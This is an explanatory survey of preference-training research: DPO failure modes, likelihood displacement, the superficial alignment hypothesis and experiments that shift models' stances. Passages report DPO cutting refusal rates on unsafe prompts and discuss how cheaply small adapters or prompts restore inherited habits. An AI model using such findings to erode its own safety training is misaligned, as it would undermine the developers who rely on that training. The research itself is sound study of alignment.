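Hybrid-DPO (HyPO) changes nothing on pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. On the others, it drops the reference term, so the pair's gradient weight stays above 0.5 until the trained model ranks the preferred answer higher. For the Great Wall pair at β = 0.1, the weight starts at 0.88 instead of 0.5.

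Yuan and colleagues trained the same Llama 3 8B SFT model for one epoch on UltraFeedback, once with DPO and once with HyPO, keeping all other settings equal. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 55.9% after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. A GPT-4 judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. Against GPT-4's answers, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.3% for DPO and 28.8% for HyPO. DPO with an added SFT term on the preferred answers improved less, reaching a win rate of 26.1% and a ranking accuracy of 56.3%.

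They also report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across several models and benchmarks. That figure comes from a fuller version of HyPO, which uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and requires an extra margin of 10 nats on every pair, so the controlled comparison is better evidence for the one-line change.

Fading weights can explain only part of the failure, at least in this run. The run used β = 0.01, so DPO's weight on a pair that starts 50 nats in the wrong order falls only from 0.5 to 0.38 by the time the pair flips. Even with the fix, two in five held-out pairs were still in the wrong order.

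The DPO result in this comparison also partly replicates the 2024 results on a newer model. Llama 3 8B was pretrained differently from Chen and colleagues' models, and its ranking accuracy after DPO was still below 60%. Yuan and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, comparing win rates rather than rankings, and HyPO again did better. All these models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so it is unclear how much better the largest current models would do.

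### What a wrong ranking says about behaviour

Preferred answers tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability whatever their quality. On test data from Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit replies, models ranked the preferred answer higher in 23% to 25% of pairs without length normalisation and 41% to 45% with it. Length therefore explains much of the worst results, but accuracies near 50% after normalisation are still close to chance.

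Chen and colleagues print some of the pairs that were hardest for Pythia 2.8B to learn. In one, a user has been asking about VPN services and ends by saying they will check a review site. The preferred reply is a long paragraph about comparing VPNs, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." The rejected reply starts with a log-probability 458 nats higher. To rank the preferred reply higher, a model would have to make a stock phrase less likely than one particular paragraph of more than a hundred words. A sensible assistant should not do that, and many users would have been happy with "You're welcome."

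At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the average loss on the VPN pair was 3.05, up from 0.693 at the start of training, so training had pushed the pair further in the wrong direction. The loss also rose on two other hard pairs, to 2.2 on one about bath toys and 0.95 on one about brainwashing. The hard pairs were generally much longer than the easy ones, and their preferred answers were less obviously better. HyPO would give pairs like these more weight, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify noise when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

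DPO practitioners often report a different measure, reward accuracy, which can make a model look much better. It counts a pair as correct if the preferred answer has gained more log-probability relative to the reference model than the rejected one has. The Great Wall pair therefore counts as correct if training has narrowed the gap at all, even if the correction is still 19 nats behind. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two measures agreed on only about half of pairs after DPO. High reward accuracy shows that training shifted relative probability toward the preferred answers, but not that the model now ranks them above the rejected ones.

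#### Win rate against ranking accuracy

To see how rankings relate to what a model writes, Chen and colleagues sampled 500 answers from Pythia 2.8B at several points during DPO, and GPT-4 judged them against answers from the starting model. The win rate and the ranking accuracy rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while the ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still going down at that point, so this was not ordinary overfitting.

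Chen and colleagues then varied the influence of the reference model by multiplying the reference log-ratio in the loss by a factor between 0 and 2. A small factor makes it easier to flip the model's ranking of a pair and lets the model move further from where it began. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together when the factor was large and the model stayed close to the reference, but models with higher ranking accuracy had lower win rates when they were far from the reference. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margin too far damages writing abilities acquired in pretraining.

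*AMaPO* (2025), a later paper that proposes another variant of DPO, still uses ranking accuracy as its main measure because tracking win rates during training is resource-intensive. It treats ranking accuracy as a predictor of performance only while the trained model stays within a certain KL distance of the reference model.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are also limited, because all the training runs used one dataset and the results mostly describe the model's behaviour on the pairs it was trained on. Still, the win rate rose early in training while nearly all the wrongly ranked pairs kept their order, so a model can come to write noticeably different answers without reversing many rankings. A low ranking accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an inherited disposition has survived.

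### When both answers lose probability

Late in training, rankings improve while answers get worse, which needs a different explanation. DPO's loss can improve while the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls further. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement". They call it benign if the lost probability goes to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

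DPO lowered the probability of the preferred answer in a very simple setting. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed, and each answer was a single token. The models went through a round of SFT on the preferred tokens, then DPO on just one prompt. When OLMo 1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and tokens such as "Maybe", "No" and "Never" gained. Some cases were harmless. For example, when Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place.

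The cause is how a language model scores tokens. At each position, the network computes a hidden vector, and a token's score, or logit, is the inner product of that vector and the token's unembedding vector. DPO moves the hidden vector in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. If the two unembeddings are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

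A toy example makes this concrete. Suppose the unembeddings have two coordinates, the first for affirmative against negative and the second for emphasis:

- "No" is (−2, 0)
- "Never" is (−3, 1)
- "Yes" is (2, 0)

The direction from "Never" to "No" is (1, −1). Adding this vector to the hidden vector lowers the logit of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2. "No" has gained on "Never", which matches the preference in the training data, but "Yes" has gained on both. Real training also changes the unembeddings, which can raise or lower the preferred token further.

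#### Similar answers and lost refusals

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden vectors, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

H⁺ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, and became more likely in the lowest-scoring subsets. The losses were not predicted by two simpler measures, how much the two answers differed in wording and how similar their final hidden vectors were.

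They then tested whether displacement could damage a disposition that developers care about. They tried to make Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, refuse even more often. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, a judge model marked refusals as better, and they trained each model on the resulting pairs with DPO. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

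In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another made refusals in general less likely, much as training to prefer "No" to "Never" had made "Yes" more likely. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied with the request caused a similar drop in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering the data gave a larger improvement.

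The experiment shows that offline preference training can greatly change an inherited disposition, and can push it in the opposite direction from the one every label supports. A developer who looked only at the falling loss would have missed this. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, so displacement is probably harmless in many ordinary uses.

#### The squeezing effect

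*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way the preferred answer can lose probability, called the squeezing effect. A model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. When training pushes one option down, every other option's logit rises in proportion to its current probability. The option that was already most likely therefore gains the most, and the others can lose probability.

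Take four possible answers with these probabilities: the model's favourite at 90%, the preferred answer at 5%, some other answer at 4%, and the rejected answer at 1%. One gradient step of size 1 that only pushes the rejected answer down gives:

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's favourite | 90% | 95.8% |
| Preferred answer | 5% | 2.3% |
| Other answer | 4% | 1.8% |
| Rejected answer | 1% | 0.2% |

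The preferred answer loses more than half its probability, although the step did not target it. DPO also directly raises the preferred answer's probability, which can outweigh the loss. But after the first word where the two answers differ, their tokens follow different text, so DPO pushes down the rejected answer's tokens without a matching upward push in that context.

The outcome depends on how likely the rejected answer was. If it was the model's most likely answer, the same step reduces it from 90% to 88.6% and raises the preferred answer from 5% to 5.7%. This fits Ren and Sutherland's view that the squeezing effect helps explain the advantage of on-policy DPO, where the model generates the rejected answers itself. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already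 ranks far below the preferred ones. The gradient from these answers can remain too large even when their loss is small.

Squeezing could be worse than a failure to flip rankings, because it could strengthen the inherited habit that training is meant to remove. Suppose another model wrote the agreeing answer about the Great Wall, in words the model in training would almost never use. Lowering the probability of that text raises the probability of whatever the model is already most likely to write, which may be its own version of the same mistake. On-policy data reduces this risk, but the refusal experiment used the models' own answers and still went wrong because too many of its pairs were alike.

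### Causes and remedies in recent work

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of displacement in DPO's derivation. The usual derivation penalises changes to the probabilities of all possible answers, but the paper proves that the same loss follows if the penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. At the optimum of this second version, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as much reward as the best one in it, every answer in the dataset has at most 37% of its original probability.

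The number comes from the shape of the KL penalty. Let t be an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The answer's term in the penalty is t × log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. When the penalty covers every answer, their probabilities can't all fall, because they must add up to one. When it covers only two, both can fall and the rest of the probability can go to text outside the penalty. The proof shows that DPO's loss allows this outcome, but not that training must reach it. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives a related diagnosis, that DPO's implicit reward isn't normalised over answers outside the data. *Suan* (2026), a study of safety training, also attributes the problem to the structure of the loss, based on its gradients.

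Pipano and colleagues replace t × log t with (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, and call the result SquaredPO. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for four epochs to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model:

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the preferred summaries that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in every later epoch, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Preferred summaries still became less likely on average under SquaredPO, but by less than under DPO. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but barely improved on the original model, so avoiding displacement is not enough to teach a preference.

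Vision-language models show a milder pattern. *ACPO* (2026) reports that under DPO the preferred answer's implicit reward, which is β times its gain in log-probability over the reference model, rose at first and then declined to about +2, while the rejected answer's fell to −25. Because +2 is positive, the preferred answer ended more likely than it began, so the late decline does not count as displacement if one compares only the start and the end. ACPO's remedy is to direct most of the training pressure at the rejected answer and keep the preferred one steady.

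Researchers disagree about what to do with pairs whose answers are too similar. Filtering them out worked for refusals, but it can discard most of a dataset. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the benefit disappeared once they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps the difficult pairs and trains on them differently, as part of a curriculum. On Llama 3 8B, this method did better than two established remedies that add a term to DPO's loss to protect the preferred answer.

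*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, by a different group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), also keeps these pairs but computes no gradient from them. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then moves the model in a direction that combines the successful changes. A change that makes both answers less likely doesn't count as a success, even if the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Chen, Chen and colleagues report improvements over existing methods on models including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. This is one of the few tests of these problems on more recent models. Their measurements on individual pairs are consistent with less displacement.

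Better data and a better optimiser might not be enough to make a model rank the preferred answer higher. The exact solution assumes that a model can set each answer's probability independently, but in a real network answers share parameters, so changing one answer's probability can change others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, with this constraint, DPO can reverse a preference even with unlimited data and no labelling errors.

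Their example has three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with one adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter makes A more likely and B less likely. Each answer starts with a probability of one third, and nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. A is usually preferred, so DPO raises the parameter. If β is 2 and only A and C are compared, A rises to 51%, C falls to 31%, and B, the best answer, falls to 19%. The average reward drops from 2 to 1.88. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered the parameter, because it scores the answers the model generates, including B.

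A language model has billions of parameters but far more possible answers, so the same kind of coupling can occur. We don't know how often it reverses a preference in practice, because the general analysis covers only models that stay close to the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues added auxiliary variables to DPO's loss to bring its solution closer to RLHF's, and the modified version agreed with held-out human preferences more often than DPO did.

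## How little it takes to turn a pretrained model into an assistant

A base model can become a usable assistant after very little training. This is good evidence that post-training is superficial for skills the base model nearly has already, but not for dispositions, because a change that takes very little information can still reverse what a model does. Some researchers go further and conclude that everything after pretraining is superficial. If that were true of dispositions, preference training could do little more than change how often inherited habits show.

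### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment, meaning both SFT and preference training, only teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to make a good assistant.

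Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts with good answers, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference training. They took three quarters of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other early-2023 assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through RLHF.

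LIMA's only post-training was SFT, so the experiment shows how little SFT it takes to make an assistant, but doesn't test whether preference training could overturn what SFT put there. Refusal is the closest thing to a disposition in the experiment. Thirteen of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and they were paired with partial or full refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

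### Where the tuned model departs from the base model

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models token by token:

1. The tuned model answers a prompt, always choosing its most likely token.
2. At each position, the base model reads the prompt and the tuned model's answer up to that point.
3. The researchers record where the tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.

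Across 1,000 prompts, the token chosen by the chat version of Llama 2 7B was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Agreement was similarly high for Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which had SFT but no RLHF. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words that set an answer's tone or structure, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", or that expressed caution or refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Words that carried facts were mostly the base model's first choice.

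These percentages make the models' behaviour look more similar than it is, because the base model predicts each token from the text the tuned model has already written. Suppose the tuned model starts its answer about the Great Wall with "Actually". A correction naturally follows that word, so the base model may predict the same tokens for the rest of the answer. If the base model had written the whole answer, it might have started with "The" and repeated the myth, so a difference of one token out of 60 could determine whether the user gets corrected.

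Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers as style, along with greetings and list markers. But whether to refuse is a disposition, and their data show that tuning changed it. Tuning changed the start of an answer most, which fits later findings that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, shows how much a few tokens can affect a model's accuracy. The team compared the base model Qwen 2.5 32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. One of these, SimpleRL, gave nearly the same next-token probabilities as the base model at more than 98% of positions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved about 8% of the problems and SimpleRL about 25%. When the base model wrote the solutions with just under 4% of the tokens taken from SimpleRL,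 its accuracy rose to SimpleRL's level. Replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's choices lowered SimpleRL's accuracy to 8%.

Where the two models differed most, SimpleRL's first choice of token was among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. Training mostly changed which of the already likely continuations the model chose, and this was enough to triple its score. The experiment tested mathematics rather than preferences, but a refusal could depend on even fewer tokens than a proof does.

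### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues also tried to make an assistant without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful, honest and careful assistant and gives three example answers, for a total of 1,011 tokens. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six aspects, including safety:

| Model and score | Base model, simple prompt | Base model, URIAL | Tuned version |
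|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, average | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2 7B, safety | 1.57 | 4.29 | 5.00 |
| Llama 2 70B, average | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 2 70B, safety | 1.50 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

The safety scores matter most here. Llama 2 70B still scored 4.88 on safety when URIAL's three examples were cut to one about renewable energy. That score can't have come from copying the removed example that answers a question about torturing a friend who stole money. The description of a responsible assistant, with one harmless example, had changed a disposition almost completely without any update to the weights.

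This change disappears as soon as someone deletes the prompt, because it is stored in the prompt. Deleting the prompt would not undo a change of the same size in the weights.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* that prompting falls further short on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. Every model they compared had a higher average score after tuning than with prompting. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 out of 10 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning, and GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99. Much of the gap came from the second turn, which URIAL's prompt doesn't demonstrate. Adding two-turn examples helped, but the gains from adding single-turn examples levelled off after 10 to 30.

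Zhao and colleagues also traced part of URIAL's success to its sampling settings, which always pick the most likely token and penalise repetition. With these settings, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. This makes the prompt look less impressive but supports the hypothesis, since the base model could already follow instructions without examples when the settings excluded its less likely tokens.

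### Skills that keep improving

The hypothesis does worse on tasks with right answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing sets of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps. Scores kept rising with more data, roughly as a power law:

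score ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples, and b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, doubling the data would raise the score by about 15%. The pattern held over the range tested, but it can't continue forever because no score can exceed 100%.

They then sorted the mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to fix most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems in GSM8K, a standard test of school mathematics, and the mathematics-trained model solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging with LIMA's own evaluation prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model's only 0.24% of the time.

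That result weakens the original case for the hypothesis, because LIMA's success rested on the same kind of judgement. Raghavendra and colleagues also dispute the claim that knowledge comes only from pretraining, because fine-tuned models could learn about events that happened after their pretraining data ended and reason with those facts.

### Counting the bits

Much of this disagreement is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the word with a number. Someone who already has a model's weights wants to reach a certain score on a task. The task's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that gets them there:

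C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's weights. P is a program, P_θ is the same program with access to the weights, and len(P) is its length in bits, not counting the weights. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks that need a long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a threshold for "short" because they see no principled way to choose one.

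No algorithm can compute the shortest length in general, so they look for short programs and treat each one as an upper bound. They use three methods, which match the three kinds of evidence that earlier researchers had offered:

- **Data.** The program contains some training examples, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions. The model's own predictions serve to compress the examples, so text that the model already finds likely takes up little space. A token with a probability of one half costs one bit. The 60-token correction about the Great Wall, at −60 nats, would cost about 87 bits.
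- **Parameters.** The program contains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and adds them to the model. The usual kind, LoRA, restricts each change to a product of two thin matrices, which takes far fewer numbers than a full update.
- **Prompts.** The program contains a compressed prompt with instructions or examples, as in URIAL, and leaves the weights alone.

They applied these methods to three open models (SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B), each taken from the end of the first stage of pretraining. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow simple rules such as avoiding commas.

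Without any adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K math problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Less than half of the 4,358-bit and 3,992-bit programs is specific to mathematics or French. The rest is ordinary Python code, since even the bare scripts for the data and prompt methods are about 3,000 bits long.

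Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, training examples in the middle range and adapters at the longest. The earlier arguments therefore describe different parts of one curve. The curve also answers part of the data-scaling objection, because it shows how both sides can be right about the same model. Olmo 3 32B gets most of the way up the scale with a few hundred bytes. But even the largest programs did not do much better than 78.4%, so reaching the top may take far more information.

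*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) proposes a stricter test, under which something is superficial only if retraining the model's final output layer can capture it. By this test, mathematical reasoning is not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that retraining the output layer produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and that they see no reason to limit "superficial" to that layer.

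#### What post-training does to program length

The same method can compare different stages of training. With a randomly initialised Olmo 3 7B, no program the researchers tried solved more than 1.1% of GSM8K. With the pretrained model, the best program reached 67.6% but needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes). SmolLM3 needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score, which amounts to a new copy of all its weights. Adapting a pretrained model therefore takes a great deal of information for some models and scores.

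After post-training, which here includes SFT and reinforcement learning, both models came close to their best scores with programs of 10,000 bits, just over a kilobyte. The best scores also rose, with SmolLM3's going from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. Some of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included material from or modelled on both GSM8K and IFEval. Still, the pattern matches the theory of preference training, in which later training makes certain behaviour easy to reach that was possible but hard to reach before.

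However, Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. An adapter of a few hundred kilobytes counts as small even if producing it required training on all 395,000 problems in their mathematics dataset.

#### Smaller still

Other researchers have reduced the number of trained parameters much further. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) adapted RoBERTa, a pretrained model, to a language task by training about 200 parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen 2.5 model to 91%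 on GSM8K by training 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well.

Twenty-six bytes are too few to teach a model arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability. *Bits That Count* uses this reasoning to test whether fine-tuning brings out an existing skill or teaches a new one. Its measure, excess description length, comes from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026). It is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels one after another while the model is still learning from them, minus the number the fully trained model would need. This estimates how much generalisable information the model took from the data. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level, and sometimes a single example was enough.

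### From skills to dispositions

Nearly all these measurements concern knowledge and skill, and a low bit count means something different for a disposition. A pretrained model has seen both sides of most arguments and can write either, so specifying which side it should take requires very little information. If a model can already argue both sides of the 11 contested topics that Bhatia and colleagues studied, describing a reversal of its stance on all of them takes 11 bits, one per topic. Yet that reversal would change the model's values about as much as possible on those topics. The bit count is low because both options were already available, which is also why the reversal is possible.

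A small amount of training can also change how a model responds to kinds of question that the training didn't cover. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for ten open models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each adapter was trained on about 343 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable. The researchers then tested the models on new kinds of question, such as how they would cope with a situation or explain it. Each question had six possible replies, one for each belief. The share of replies that matched the trained belief rose by 14 to 24 percentage points, from an average of 16.7% before training.

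The training also changed the models' behaviour. Models trained to express incapability answered "I don't know" more often than models trained to express capability, and 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on factual questions that both could answer correctly. When Wu and colleagues removed the counselling scenario used in training or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, 44% to 88% of the shift in replies remained.

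This is good evidence that a small amount of data can produce a change that transfers, though some of the shift may be shallower than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift fell to 6.1 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular once the researchers subtracted each reply's score in a neutral context to correct for a general preference for certain replies. They used SFT rather than preference training, and they did not train the models further to see whether the beliefs would fade.

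The size of a change also doesn't determine how easy it is to reverse, except in one narrow sense. If a developer adds a 151-kilobyte adapter to a model, a program of about the same length can subtract it. But only someone who has the adapter can write that program, and ordinary further training may never produce the same reversal.

Quick reversals in experiments can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, after which it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this almost at once. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

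There is some evidence that pretraining can supply a disposition that later training brings out. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compares ordinary pretraining with a version designed to give the model certain values from the first token. On a multiple-choice test of those values, the two pretrained models scored 49.3% and 52.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. After the same kind of SFT, they scored 55.2% and 66.7%. If this result holds more widely, testing only the base model could miss an inherited disposition that matters later. In this case, though, SFT and pretraining push the model in the same direction, whereas preference training against an inherited habit has to work against earlier training.

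To connect the hypothesis to dispositions, researchers could measure the task complexity of a disposition. The definition isn't limited to skills, so the score could be the share of answers that agree with a mistaken user. In the earlier example, where training cut agreement from 60% to 4%, they would look for the shortest program that brings it back to 60%, and the shortest that raises it to 60% in a similar model that never had the habit. If the first model needs 500 bytes and the second needs 500 kilobytes, most of the habit was still there after training. If both need about the same, training has probably removed whatever made the habit easy to restore. Researchers would also have to score the programs on long conversations and unfamiliar topics.

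Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their measure in a similar way, to judge how much easier releasing a model's weights makes an unsafe task. Their method gives only upper bounds, so it could show that a habit is easy to restore but not prove that it is hard to restore.

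## Controlled experiments that try to reverse a model's values

Preference training can reverse a stance a model learned during SFT if the two answers in each training pair take different sides. The answers in ordinary preference data seldom do, so most preference training leaves a model's opinions roughly as they were after SFT. The most detailed evidence comes from Bhatia and colleagues, who chose the data for both stages and measured the models' stances throughout.

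### How fine-tuning sets a stance

The researchers took 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty, from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts by people in 75 countries. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o estimates the probability that each of a model's answers supports, opposes or stays neutral on the topic, and the average over all answers is the model's stance. The researchers agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of 100 sampled answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

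The experiments measure drift with two numbers for each stage of training. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's average probability from the start of the stage to the end. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each one on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, or on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, an increase that occurred within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

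The models reproduced the stances in their fine-tuning data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca examples supported the topic in question. Neither dataset's makers were trying to teach opinions. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62% were refusals or close to it, so a model fine-tuned on WildChat may have learned to avoid the question more than to weigh both sides.

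### Why standard preference data change little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained these models on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, using about 61,000 pairs from each. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. They describe the result as "minimal to no value drift", but some of the changes on UltraFeedback were substantial:

| Change in probability of support | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
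| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A probability shift of 0.27 is too large to call "minimal" when a shift of 0.38 counted as a large effect of SFT. But nearly all of this probability came from neutral answers, and opposition never rose by more than 0.10, so none of these runs turned a model from support to opposition. Most of the drift happened in the first half of training, which suggests that more training on the same pairs would not have added much.

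Their explanation is that the pairs contain almost no information about values. To check this, they had GPT-4o judge the stance of both answers in each pair and measured the distance between the two stances. The distance is zero if both answers are equally neutral and about 1.4 if one clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. For most pairs in both datasets, it was close to zero. The preferred answer was usually longer, better written or different in tone, but took the same side as the rejected one.

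This changes how to interpret the many cases in which preference training left a disposition unchanged. If a rater picks the clearer of two answers that both favour immigration, the label does not penalise that stance, so its survival after a million such pairs does not show that it can resist preference training. The same explanation could apply to Google's Gemini models, whose safety behaviour also seems to come mostly from SFT.

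### Training for and against a stance

To separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs whose answers do disagree. They picked 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the same two datasets and had Qwen 2.5 72B write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it. In one condition they marked every supporting answer as preferred, and in the other they swapped the labels. Both conditions use the same texts, so any difference in outcome must come from the direction of the labels and from where the model started.

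Averaging the figures in their appendix over all 11 topics gives the following changes in the probability of the stance that training rewarded, for models fine-tuned on WildChat:

| Algorithm | Llama 3 3B, support rewarded | Llama 3 3B, opposition rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, support rewarded | Qwen 3 4B, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
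| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO changed stances very little in the UltraFeedback runs but a great deal here, with less than a sixth as many pairs. This strongly supports the explanation about the data.

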